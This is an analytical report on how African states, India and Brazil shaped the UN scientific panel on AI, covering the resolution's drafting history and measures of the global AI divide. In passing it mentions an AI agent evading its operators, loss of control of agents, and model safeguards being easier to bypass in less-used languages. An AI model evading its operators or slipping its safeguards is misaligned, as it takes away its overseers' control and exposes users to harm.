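Participation in the separate documents is a better test. Countries could choose which to join. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, an analysis from an Indian think tank, describes this approach as useful for a developing country hosting a summit. Twenty-two countries signed the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes access to basic AI resources. Twenty-four endorsed principles for retraining workers. Twenty countries and UNICEF joined an alliance on using AI to include people who are often left out. The general declaration had about four times as many supporters as any of these.

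#### Computing power and languages

India presented its own programme as a model for sharing computing power. The government aims to provide more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, as public infrastructure. At a summit session, an Indian official, Saurabh Garg, also proposed Maitri, a platform through which countries would share computing power, data and models, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). Supporters of the idea wanted developing countries to build AI themselves, not only buy it. Research could help determine which arrangements for sharing chips serve many users at a reasonable cost, a question the declaration leaves open.

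India got developers of frontier models to promise to test them in many languages, as part of a set of voluntary commitments launched at the summit. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, called this the first commitment of its kind and credited years of research and advocacy, but noted that it is not binding. A developer might put the same questions to a model in English, Hindi and Swahili and compare how often it goes wrong. Such a test would help a clinic choose a system, and could also show whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English complies when asked in Hindi.

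The companies also promised to provide data on AI use and jobs, Nolan reported. This data could matter more to an assessor than anything in the declaration, because companies hold records of how people use their systems that outside researchers cannot collect. Its value will depend on how much the companies release and whether the figures separate, say, Indian call-centre workers from software engineers in California.

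#### Safety

The declaration's brief passage on secure and trusted AI calls a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" important, and favours technical solutions and voluntary measures led by industry. It also recognises the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practice. It does not mention catastrophic risk or loss of control. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists the summit's 12 main outcome documents by title. They include papers on child safety and climate, but no title refers to catastrophic risk.

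India's programme also covered frontier AI. At one session, ministers and safety experts discussed international coordination. The Government of India's account of the session, *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, warned that frontier capabilities were "advancing faster than the institutions designed to govern them". It said developing economies should act together to shape safety standards, so that they would not simply have to follow rules made elsewhere.

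At the Global Dialogue in Geneva that July, India's minister of state for external affairs, Kirti Vardhan Singh, called for human oversight, respect for human rights and the prevention of misuse, according to The Tribune's *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse*. So India supports work on safety in general terms, but its plans for access are much more detailed. In June, it used its few minutes before the panel to warn against too much attention to risk.

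### Brazil wanted UN leadership and open technology

Brazil's delegate told the June briefing that the UN was the "most legitimate, inclusive, and appropriate forum" for discussing AI, according to UN Transcripts. Brazil feared that competing institutions would make it harder to use AI for development. It also wanted technical standards that let different systems work together and keep access broad, which it called an economic necessity for developing countries. A hospital may have to stay with its current supplier, whatever the price, if its records are in a format that other suppliers' systems can't read.

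Brazil gave priority to AI's threats to democracy. Its delegate called the integrity of information one of the most urgent issues and mentioned biased algorithms, deepfakes and coordinated manipulation. AI systems now influence what billions of people see and who earns money from it. The subject was pressing in Brazil, which was due to hold a general election that October. The delegate did not mention biological attacks, loss of control or frontier models.

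Brazil said less about what the panel should study than India or Uganda did. It welcomed the appointment of Teresa Ludermir, the Brazilian computer scientist on the panel, as a sign of the broader approach to AI that it had long favoured. It also expected the panel's reports to contain evidence-based recommendations that would guide national debates, a position closer to the G77's than to India's. Brazil did not raise copyright, payment for data or employment in its statement.

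#### The BRICS statement

Brazil had set out its wider views a year earlier, when it hosted the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro. BRICS is a group of 11 emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. On 6 July 2025, its leaders issued a separate statement on AI, which supported open-source AI and the worldwide sharing of technology and knowledge (Cardoso, 2025, *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*). They wanted global governance with the UN "at its core" (MLex, 2025, *BRICS leaders call for global efforts for AI governance at Rio summit*). The summit was the first at which AI governance had a significant place on the BRICS agenda.

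President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva said that AI must not be a privilege for the few or a means for millionaires to manipulate others, according to *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* (D'Auria, 2025), a report for Brazil's BRICS presidency. The BRICS leaders' statement aimed at fair access for all countries, whatever their level of development.

The statement only partly shows Brazil's own position, because the other members had to agree to the text. India and South Africa also joined it, and China has its own reasons to support open technology. At the June briefing, China asked for AI to be open sourced to narrow the gap between countries. Still, Brazil held the presidency and chose to give AI a separate statement, and the call for UN leadership matches what Brazil's delegate told the General Assembly a year later.

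Openness is the Brazilian priority that bears most directly on catastrophic risk. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, a Brazilian university can adapt it to local needs and run it on its own computers. But if researchers later found that the model helped people with little training to make a dangerous virus, the developer could not take back the copies already downloaded, and users could remove many of the safeguards.

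In their main declaration, the BRICS leaders said that global governance should "mitigate potential risks and address the needs of all countries", according to *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations* (2025), a report from the Russian state news agency TASS. That wording leaves open how to weigh the benefits of an open model against the danger of releasing it. An assessment could help by comparing what open and closed models of similar ability have allowed people to do, but Brazil did not ask the panel for such a comparison in June.

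### Where the three differ

| Subject | African Union and African states | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements on the UN panel | Six states spoke in June 2026, none for the African Group | Spoke in June 2026 | Spoke in June 2026 |
| AI divide | Computing power and skills under African control; capacity to evaluate advanced systems | Shared computing power; ways for developing countries to benefit | Compatible technical standards; fair access |
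| Work | African-led research on the labour market; retraining | Retraining; company data on AI use and jobs | Not raised in June 2026 |
| Data | Open data in Africa; Uganda wanted a share of the profits | Filling gaps in data | Not raised in June 2026 |
| Open models | South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia supported open-source AI through BRICS | Open-source applications "where appropriate", through the New Delhi Declaration | Open-source AI, through BRICS |
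| Catastrophic risk | The Union wanted a part in debates on "existential risks" | Wanted risks studied, but not as the sole focus | Not raised in June 2026 |

India and most African countries have different questions about AI largely because India is building it and they are buying it. Indian officials planning a public computing network need to know how many chips it takes to train a useful model and whether a small model would be enough. Uganda's health ministry is more likely to ask whether a foreign product works for its patients, what happens to their data, and what the ministry could do if the supplier doubled the price. A report on the "AI divide" could answer the Indian questions at length and barely address the Ugandan ones.

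The two positions also lead to different worries about frontier AI. If India builds very capable models, it will be responsible for controlling them. Countries that only buy such systems face the danger without being able to inspect the models or stop their development. Both kinds of country have reason to want good research on loss of control, though neither India nor Uganda argued this in June.

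When the Group of 77 (G77) proposed its research themes in February 2025, it did not mention jobs or the taking of data, and it put all the dangers of AI under one vague heading. The African Union had adopted a much longer list of risks seven months earlier and had called for research on the labour market. The G77's omission of those subjects was therefore a poor guide to what its members cared about. The same may be true of catastrophic risk, at least for the African Union, which had used the word "existential", while the G77 did not use it in any of its three consultation statements.

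None of these governments asked the panel to leave out catastrophic risk. India's request for equal attention is the most likely to reduce the panel's coverage of it, but India also accepted that risks needed rigorous study. Most of the others spent their time on different subjects. Each delegation had three minutes at the June briefing, after which the microphone cut off automatically. Algeria's delegate, who gave the most serious warning about advanced AI of any African speaker, ran out of time while still asking questions.

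## How much of this entered the panel's mandate?

The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's mandate, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. India, Brazil and Algeria told the panel what they wanted from it almost ten months later, in June 2026. The four-page resolution describes the panel's subject in one short phrase. The G77 won a guaranteed place in the panel's leadership and some wording on capacity building, but no list of subjects for the experts to study.

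Two ambassadors, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain, facilitated the talks. They wrote an elements paper, then a "zero draft" (the UN's name for the first version of a resolution), and then four revisions. According to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025), governments went through the zero draft five times between 1 April and 12 May. It also lists two sessions for outside groups, which matches Rahimi-Midani's complaint that civil society, academics and companies were invited only twice, for a couple of hours each time.

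The drafts are good evidence of what negotiators added and dropped, but much weaker evidence of who insisted on each change, because they do not record which government asked for it.

### From the elements paper to the zero draft

The facilitators proposed in their United Nations elements paper of 28 February 2025 that the panel assess the "opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks" of AI. They also proposed two more specific tasks. One was research on capacity-building gaps, a narrower version of what the G77 had wanted. The other was "horizon scanning", a regular search for coming developments, with early warnings about fast-moving AI technologies. Horizon scanning would have been useful to anyone worried about frontier AI.

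The zero draft of 19 March dropped horizon scanning and early warnings. Instead of researching capacity gaps, the panel would analyse AI, "identifying capacity building gaps and model biases". A model is biased if it makes systematic errors, for example by misreading medical questions more often in Tigrinya than in English. The draft did not define "model biases". The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) asked what the term meant and proposed deleting it. It also wanted a clear statement that the panel would not conduct new research.

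The zero draft split the panel into two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, and the General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, with eight seats for each of the UN's five regional groups. The African, Asia-Pacific, and Latin American and Caribbean groups, which include most developing countries, would have filled 24 of the 40 elected seats.

Those seats would have given their holders little say over which subjects the panel examined. Under the facilitators' proposal, the appointed experts on the Expert Committee would oversee everything the panel published and "define research areas", while the members elected by governments would only contribute. One of the committee's two chairs would come from a developing country, but the Secretary-General would choose both.

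### The plenary that lasted 20 days

The first revision, on 15 May, came closest to the structure the G77 wanted. It created a "Plenary on AI", a body under the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a summary by a civil-society project on digital policy. The plenary would elect half of a 20-member committee, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other half. The committee would then choose the panel's 40 experts. The G77 had rejected a selection committee in March, but governments would elect ten members of this one through the plenary.

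The same revision narrowed the panel's task to reviewing "existing research" on opportunities, risks and impacts. CADE's summary of the task does not mention capabilities, capacity gaps or model biases. Developing countries lost the only mention of a knowledge gap that earlier drafts had singled out for them, and safety researchers lost an explicit instruction to assess what AI systems can do. The panel no longer had to study either subject, but it still could, since nobody can judge the risk of an AI-aided biological attack without looking at capabilities.

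On 4 June the facilitators removed the plenary and the committee. Under the second revision put before the UN General Assembly, the Secretary-General would invite applications and recommend a "closed list" of 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. He would give "due consideration" to nominations from governments and others. Governments could comment on the panel's work once a year. The revision also dropped the zero draft's request that the Dialogue's co-chairs pass participants' suggestions on to the panel.

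The second revision also made two lasting changes, requiring the annual report to be "non-prescriptive" and having the panel elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) explains that the first revision had instead distributed the leadership among the regional groups.

Global Partners Digital (GPD), which campaigns for civil society to have a larger role, criticised this draft on 17 June as a "clear regression". It objected that states would have too much control over appointments and that civil society would be confined to a single part of the Dialogue. It also wanted formal links to the UN's human rights bodies. GPD described the new process as more "state-centric", which is only partly right. The Assembly would now appoint the experts directly, but from a list drawn up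 by the Secretary-General, and governments had just lost their plenary.

The G77 refused to support the same draft for nearly the opposite reason. According to GPD, the bloc insisted that governments have the primary role in AI governance and wanted arrangements that would help developing countries write their own AI policies, laws and regulations. A committee of independent selectors, which would have satisfied GPD, would not have addressed the bloc's main complaint.

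### The last changes

The third revision, which governments at the UN General Assembly received on 24 June, partly met the G77's demands. It added a paragraph on capacity building and promised "balanced geographic representation" in the sentence that created the panel. The panel would hear governments' views up to twice a year. In March the bloc had asked for openness about funding, and the revision required donors' voluntary contributions to be public.

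The Dialogue's agenda changed more than the panel's. In the second revision, its item on capacity was only the phrase "capacity gaps". The third revision expanded this to include access to AI applications and training in high-performance computing for developing countries. It also added open-source software, open data and open AI models. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) also lists additions that affected the panel, including the right to form working groups and consult outside experts, a ban on UN employees, and a limit of two members per nationality.

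The fourth revision of the draft before the UN General Assembly, which followed on 17 July, said the Secretary-General would take account of candidates from countries at "varying levels of technological development", including developing countries. However, it no longer mentioned nominations by governments, although a role in nominations was one of the G77's core priorities. It also replaced the limit on nationality with a limit on affiliation, so a dozen Americans could in principle have joined the panel if they came from enough different universities.

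In a letter dated 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) placed this version under a silence procedure, meaning it would count as agreed unless a government objected before 1 p.m. on 18 July. The text changed again before August, so some governments were evidently not satisfied.

The final resolution restored "due consideration" for governments' nominees but no longer mentioned anyone else's, and it limited how many members could share a nationality or affiliation. The largest late change was to the Dialogue's outcome. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) reports that governments had disagreed over a plan to negotiate a General Assembly resolution on AI governance. The facilitators first reduced this to a declaration, and governments then settled for consultations on "common understandings". This was weaker than the clear outcome the G77 had wanted.

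### What the bloc asked for and what it got

| G77 request | What resolution 79/325 provides | Granted? |
|---|---|---|
| A focus on sustainable development | An aim of the Dialogue, but no mention in the panel's task | In part |
| A list of themes | Seven topics for the Dialogue, none for the panel | No |
| Power to commission studies | A review of existing research | No |
| A plenary of governments | A session with the co-chairs at the General Assembly, up to twice a year | No |
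| A bureau elected by governments | Two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, elected by the panel's own members | No |
| Capacity building, including fellowships or training | Encouragement for UN agencies to use the panel's work; no fellowships | In part |
| Fair representation at every level | One co-chair from a developing country; geographical balance among members | Largely |
| No selection committee | A list from the Secretary-General, which the Assembly approves | Yes |
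| A part in nominations | "Due consideration" for governments' nominees | In part |
| Openness about funding | Public voluntary contributions | Yes |
| No high-level review of the panel | A review that the Assembly "may" hold in 2027, where earlier drafts had "shall" | In part |

The bloc did best on representation and worst on its attempts to influence the research. The rule on co-chairs is its firmest gain because it leaves no discretion. The G77's consultation statements had asked only for fair representation in general, and the facilitators had included a developing-country chair in the zero draft. By August the rule was stronger because the members would elect that chair themselves.

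Capacity building was the bloc's first priority, and the result is harder to judge. In the third revision, the Assembly "decides" that the panel's work "shall contribute" to UN cooperation on the subject. In the final text, it "stresses" that this work "will contribute to informing and improving" capacity-building efforts. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) treats the change as a strengthening. The final text states the purpose more clearly, but a decision normally binds UN bodies more firmly than an expression of emphasis, and no version came with a budget.

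The Assembly also took up a small part of the request for new studies by encouraging UN agencies to conduct "research, mapping and analysis" on capacity building, within their existing resources. An agency could survey which African universities have enough computing power to train a model, and the panel could review the results. But the panel cannot order the survey, and the agency may decide to spend its money on more urgent work.

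### "Opportunities, risks and impacts"

The UN General Assembly told the panel to review existing research "related to the opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence", which covers almost any civilian subject. The replacement of call-centre workers in Manila with chatbots is an impact. A hospital that gives patients' records to a foreign developer for free puts those patients at risk, and the developer's profit is arguably also an impact. Cheap AI advice for cassava farmers is an opportunity, and an AI agent that evades its operators is a risk.

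The resolution does not require the panel to cover any of these subjects. It does not contain the words "labour", "employment", "frontier" or "catastrophic", or set how much space each topic should get. The panel could devote half of its report to jobs and a paragraph to loss of control, or the reverse, and still comply with its mandate. India could fairly argue that a report on risks alone would fall short, because the Assembly listed opportunities too, but the resolution does not support India's request for "equal attention".

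The Dialogue's seven topics are more specific and include safe, secure and trustworthy AI; capacity gaps; human rights; human oversight; and the social, economic and cultural effects of AI. The Assembly also said the Dialogue should help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to closing digital divides. The panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, so its members have a practical reason to write something useful for that agenda, though they have no duty to follow it.

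The restriction to existing research is less neutral than the rest of the sentence because it favours subjects that researchers have already studied. This puts questions about informal traders in poor countries at a disadvantage. The restriction can also hold back work on frontier AI when developers keep their test results private.

### Why governments settled for a vague text

In June 2026, a few days before the panel's co-chairs briefed the Assembly, Oweke explained that developing countries had sought a "tenuous link" between governments and the panel, and that the Global North "fervently opposed" any such link. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted what he calls a "vague resolution out of political expediency".

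Oweke negotiated for the G77, so he was a party to this dispute, and a tenuous link is much less than the bloc had asked for in March. His description fits the first revision better. The plenary in that draft could discuss the panel's work and offer input, and CADE's summary mentions no power to approve reports. The drafts also confirm that the plenary disappeared from the text in June. They do not show that Western governments removed it, though the European Union's emphasis on scientific independence makes it likely that they did.

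Oweke describes wide agreement on two other points. Governments wanted to protect the experts from large technology companies, which fund much AI research. They also wanted to keep the UN's own agencies at a distance, because those agencies compete for shrinking donations and lobby governments for larger mandates. He writes that member states therefore called on a group of agencies to support the panel, rather than entrusting this to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone.

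The resolution bars UN employees from the panel but allows company employees if they disclose their interests and no more than two come from the same firm. Morse and her Oxford colleagues had proposed excluding company employees.

The mandate is also vague about procedure. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of governments adopts the rules on conflicts of interest, report preparation and decision-making. The AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to both write and administer such rules. The rules for settling disagreements can affect coverage as much as a list of themes does, because a subject on which 40 people cannot agree may get only a few cautious sentences.

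### The exclusion of military AI

The one firm limit on the panel's mandate is that it may not deal with AI for military purposes. This limit came from the Global Digital Compact, which was itself confined to the "non-military domain". The second revision of the resolution mentioned the limit only in describing the Compact. The third stated that the resolution did not cover military AI, and the fourth extended the limit to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue. The G77 did not raise the matter in its consultation statements.

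The exclusion prevents the panel from assessing some of the most serious catastrophic risks, including autonomous weapons, the use of AI in nuclear command, and the danger that two armies' AI systems will escalate a crisis before anyone can intervene. The panel can describe how competition leads companies to release models quickly, but it cannot examine an arms race between states.

Developing countries also lose out, because the panel cannot examine whether AI drones and targeting systems misidentify farmers as fighters, or what happens to the data that armies collect about the people under their control. Civilians in a poor country at war may first encounter advanced AI through such a system, possibly one that a foreign government supplied. The African Union had planned its own expert group on AI, peace and security, which could examine some of these questions for the continent.

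The mandate still covers much dangerous civilian AI. If a small group used a commercial chatbot to design a virus, or a company lost control of an AI agent, the panel could study it. Dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military applications, are harder to place. For example, software that finds diseased crops in drone images can be adapted to find soldiers. GPD warned in June 2025 that the exclusion of military AI could rule out many such systems despite their consequences for human rights, but only a strict reading would have that effect. The Assembly excluded AI "for military purposes", so the panel could examine the crop software as a farming tool and leave out its battlefield use. The Assembly did not say whether the mandate covers police or border systems that an army also uses.

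### The vote on the members

With so much left open, the choice of members mattered more. AP (2026) reported that the Secretary-General chose his 40 nominees after a review by the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. All three belong to the UN system, and governments had wanted to limit that system's role in the panel to administrative and logistical help. The list included two Americans and two Chinese experts, the most allowed from any one nationality.

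On 12 February 2026, the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not record a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, whom its delegate accused of close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Mexico regretted that the Assembly had to vote on the list as a whole.

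The US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a "significant overreach" and said the UN had neither the mandate nor the competence for it. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and she criticised the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members. She urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle new technologies.

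The charge of overreach is hard to reconcile with the resolution's text. The panel reviews research and may not prescribe policy, so governments cede no authority over AI to it. Nobody had called for a vote when the Assembly created it six months earlier. The complaint about transparency is stronger, because the resolution required published criteria for applicants but did not require the Secretary-General to explain his choices among qualified candidates. The US objections, as AP and the UN reported them, were about who should deal with AI. Lovelace did not ask the panel to study any subject more or less.

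Other governments used the meeting to make requests of the new members, which the panel was free to decline. China wanted capacity building to be a "core issue" in the panel's work. The United Kingdom asked the experts to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

The 40 members therefore largely chose the subjects themselves. According to UN Transcripts, Bengio told the Assembly in June that the whole panel had chosen the themes of its seven working groups, picking those it considered most pressing for policy. The members then ranked the groups by how well they felt able to contribute to each, so the Secretary-General's choice of members also helped determine how much expertise each subject received.

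## What would an assessment of the AI divide have to measure?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave the digital divide a section of its July 2026 report, although its mandate did not require it to study the subject. The panel defined the AI divide as the gap between those who have access to AI and those who do not, but argued that access is only part of the problem. A hospital may have good software and no way to treat the patients the software identifies. A country whose people use chatbots every day may have no say in which languages those chatbots handle well. An assessor would need different measures for these problems, and the measures now available give very different impressions of how wide the divide is.

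### From access to outcomes

The panel set out five stages between an AI system and its effect on an economy:

1. Technology, meaning the available models and chips, determines what is possible.
2. Access determines who could use it. People get access through an internet connection, a cloud service, or an API, which lets one company's software call on another company's model. The panel stressed that access creates no economic value by itself.
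3. Adoption happens when people build AI into their daily work and decisions. They usually need good data, new skills and a different way of organising the job. The upfront costs can be high, managers may not know which uses will pay off, and staff may resist.
4. Diffusion is the spread of AI from its first users to other firms, sectors and countries. It is uneven, because some have more money and stronger institutions than others.
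5. Economic outcomes, such as changes in productivity and employment, depend on how far AI has spread and what people do with it.

A country can get stuck at any of these stages, as the eye-screening software used in India shows. Diabetes can damage the retina, and many patients notice nothing until they have lost some of their sight. The software examines a photograph of the eye and flags signs of disease. According to the panel, it has helped save thousands of people from preventable blindness, together with an existing care network that made sure patients got treatment.

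A clinic without such a network might install the same software. Even if the camera and connection work and a nurse has a correct result within minutes, a patient may lose her sight if the nearest eye specialist is a day's journey away and she cannot afford the trip. An assessor who counted clinics with the software, or even patients screened, would still record a success.

| Stage | Question about eye screening | What an assessor could measure |
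|---|---|---|
| Technology | Can the software do the job here? | Accuracy on photographs from local clinics |
| Access | Can clinics get it and run it? | Share of clinics with a camera, reliable power and a licence |
| Adoption | Do staff use it in routine care? | Share of diabetic patients whom staff screen each year |
| Diffusion | Has it reached beyond the first clinics? | Screening rates by district, income and sex |
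| Outcomes | Do patients and the economy gain? | Patients treated, sight saved, cost per patient |

Studies of the same kind of tool can measure different stages, such as adoption and outcomes. In Rwanda, health workers responded well to an AI system that gave clinical advice and translated to and from Kinyarwanda, which is evidence about adoption. Later studies in Kenya found that similar support in English improved outcomes. Even alongside the Kenyan results, the favourable response from staff in Rwanda does not establish that the system there made patients healthier.

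In farming, the benefits of AI are also hard to separate from those of the aid that comes with it. Some early-warning systems use AI to combine weather data, satellite images and crop conditions, so that aid agencies can send families cash before a harvest fails. The panel cited evidence from 12 countries that early payments and similar help led to more regular and varied meals and meant fewer families had to sell their belongings. A drought warning helps farmers little if they have no money to act on it. To find out what the AI added, researchers would have to compare these families with others who received the same cash without the earlier warning.

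Good early results can mislead. The panel described a 2025 experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than those without AI, and those who used a tutoring system that gave hints and step-by-step guidance did 127% better. But the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed in a later assessment. An education ministry that tracked only how many students used AI, or how well they did in practice, would have thought the chatbot was working.

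The gains from AI may also be slow to appear, which makes them harder to measure. Factories had electricity for decades before their productivity clearly rose, because owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. Weak results from AI today are therefore poor evidence against large gains later, though they do not show that gains are coming either. Conservative forecasts cited by the panel put AI's contribution to productivity at under 1% over ten years, while others project an economy 5% to 7% larger. The panel thought national statistical offices would need better methods, and more data from AI developers, to track these effects.

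The chain also does not address Danish's question about who gains from AI. A hospital can become more productive by using AI, but the country gains little if the hospital pays most of the savings to a foreign supplier. The panel called distribution "the unresolved core question", but gave no figure for the developing countries' share.

### How wide is the gap in computing power?

In 2025, 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States, 15% was in China and 10% was in all other countries combined, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A cluster is a large group of linked chips used to train or run AI models.

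The gap is even wider per person. The United States has about 75% of this computing power and 4.2% of the world's people, while the world outside the United States and China has about 10% of the computing power and 79% of the people. Per person, the United States therefore has about 140 times as much computing power as the world outside the two countries. It has about 20 times as much per person as China, which in turn has about seven times as much as everyone else.

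These ratios measure where the machines are rather than who uses them. A start-up in Nairobi that rents chips in Virginia adds to the American share. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and many of their questions presumably go to American data centres. The ratio of 140 to 1 therefore greatly overstates the gap in access to ready-made AI. It is more informative about control, because a foreign government or company could cut off the start-up's access to those chips.

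The panel counted only the largest known clusters, so it could miss facilities that companies and governments keep secret, and it would leave out a university's small cluster. Investment gives a rough check. The panel noted that five large American companies spend around three times as much on capital investment as the rest of the world combined, which is consistent with a US share of about 75%, though these companies build some of their data centres abroad.

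"All other countries" is also a mixed group, which puts Japan, Germany and the United Arab Emirates together with Malawi. If the group's rich countries, with about 13% of the world's people, had half of its computing power, the remaining countries would have 5% of the total for 66% of the world's people. The American advantage over them would then rise to about 240 to 1. The true split could be more equal than this, or less. An assessor interested in the Global South would have to report its share separately.

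### Use and connectivity

The gap in use is much smaller. Between April and June 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South. The panel gave these figures in a November brief on building AI capacity, according to *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026), which drew on a report by Morocco World News.

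That is a ratio of less than 2 to 1. The ratio for computing power covers different groups of countries, but this explains little of the difference between the two. Using a chatbot takes a phone and a connection, while training a large model takes thousands of expensive chips. A minister who wants farmers to get advice from AI should look at the figures on use, but one who worries that foreign companies could withdraw that advice should look at computing power.

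The percentage of people who use AI is also a weak measure of adoption, because on its own it does not separate a student who tried a chatbot once from an accountant who works with one all day. National averages also hide differences within a country. The T20 South Africa policy brief *Unlocking AI Capacity in Low-and Middle-Income Countries (LMICs)* points out that the AI divide can also run between generations, men and women, and office and manual workers.

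Even estimates of how many people lack internet access vary. About two billion people, or 24% of the world's population, were offline in 2026, according to Boechat's account of the November brief. The panel had put the share at 25% in July. That same month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told an AI conference in Shanghai that "one-third of humanity" was offline, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). He may have relied on an older estimate. A third is roughly 775 million more people than 24%, so anyone who switched from one figure to the other could report a large drop in the number of people offline when nothing had changed.

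### Measuring influence

The panel claimed that the divide also concerns a country's capacity to influence how others develop AI. This capacity consists of infrastructure, talent and governance, each of which affects the others. Researchers often move abroad when they have no chips to work with, and a ministry cannot test the models that foreign companies want to sell it without researchers. Its officials then have little to contribute when other governments write technical standards, and those standards may not suit their country.

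Some parts of the AI divide are easy to count. Only 13 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025 came from outside the United States and China. The panel reported that the private sector produced 91% of the total. Companies therefore make most decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and even the American government has less control over those decisions than one might assume from the national totals.

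Influence over governance is much harder to measure. The panel's figure of 118 countries outside the major discussions is narrower than it sounds. It matches a count in *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the UN's temporary advisory body on AI. The body's members checked which countries had joined a sample of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all seven, and 118 belonged to none.

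The sample left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI, so a country that had taken part in all three could still be among the 118. Taking part in the UN panel or the Global Dialogue would not remove it from the list either.

Membership is also a poor guide to influence. If the advisory body's sample could have included the New Delhi declaration, which 90 countries endorsed, the number of countries outside every initiative would probably have fallen sharply, but few of the endorsing countries would have gained much influence over AI developers.

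The panel criticised the usual measures of capacity for similar reasons. These measures count investments, training programmes and institutions, but don't show whether people have become more capable or whether their surroundings let them use what they know. For instance, fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, but a government can publish one without employing anyone who can test a model.

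Rich countries have this problem too. According to Boechat, 83% of OECD members have a body responsible for governing AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before officials start using a system. An assessor who counted governing bodies would rate these governments more than twice as highly as one who counted required risk assessments. An assessor could better measure influence over developers by tracking what happens after a complaint. If Ethiopia's health ministry reported dangerous errors in Tigrinya, for example, the assessor could record whether the developer fixed them and how long it took.

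| Measure | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the 500 largest known clusters | US 75%, China 15%, all others 10% | 2025 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
| Notable AI models | US 59, China 35, all others 13 | 2025 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
| Working-age people who used generative AI | Global North 28.8%, Global South 16.2% | April–June 2026 | Boechat |
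| People offline | About two billion (24%) | 2026 | Boechat |
| Countries in none of seven AI initiatives outside the UN | 118 | 2024 | *Governing AI for Humanity* |

### The November brief on capacity-building

The panel returned to the subject in its second thematic brief, published in November 2026, shortly before an AI safety summit in Barbados. The brief's main finding is that countries do not have to develop frontier models to benefit from AI. They can use existing systems, run or adapt models that anyone can download, or build their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Whichever they choose, the results depend on data, suitable computing power, skills, ways of working and institutions.

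The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary on the network's website, reports that AI designed for specific tasks has already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. It also gives examples of how countries have built capacity, including national training programmes, shared computing and locally developed language resources.

Language was one of the panel's main concerns. Models perform much worse in many less-used languages, and their safety protections are sometimes easier to get around in those languages. The panel pointed to sets of test questions written with native speakers, which a country can use to find out how a system performs for its own population. This is one of the cheaper gaps to close. A few nurses and linguists could write several hundred medical questions in Luganda, and officials could use them to test every system a supplier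 offered.

In the brief, the panel found that data and the rules for managing it can be reused more than anything else a country pays for, yet receive the least investment, Xinhua reported. A good collection of Luganda speech could serve a health service, a bank and a school system. It would still be useful after the models trained on it were obsolete, and would hold its value much longer than chips.

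Press accounts differ on whether the panel made a recommendation. Boechat wrote that it "urged" countries to build systems suited to their own needs. The passage Xinhua quoted says only that countries "can" develop narrower systems or adapt existing models, and UNIN described the brief as a way to help governments decide which route suits them. The milder version fits the rule that the panel's work must not prescribe policy.

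One conclusion in the brief seems too optimistic. According to Xinhua, the panel suggested that countries can avoid many of AI's risks if they build up their own capacity in this way and frontier models have effective guardrails. That is reasonable for risks from a country's own use of AI, such as a hospital relying on a chatbot that invents treatments. But a country that used only small, specialised systems would still be exposed to a cyberattack or a pandemic that someone started with a frontier model elsewhere. Preventing those would depend on the guardrails, over which few developing countries have any say.

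### Adapt, build or share?

Governments and researchers disagree about what to spend money on. The main options are to adapt models that others have made, build computing power at home, or share facilities with other countries. The United Nations agenda for the Global Dialogue includes both high-performance computing in developing countries and open-source models, without prioritising either. All three options mostly improve technology and access. None would help the patient who cannot reach an eye specialist, and help with travel costs might benefit her more than a data centre would.

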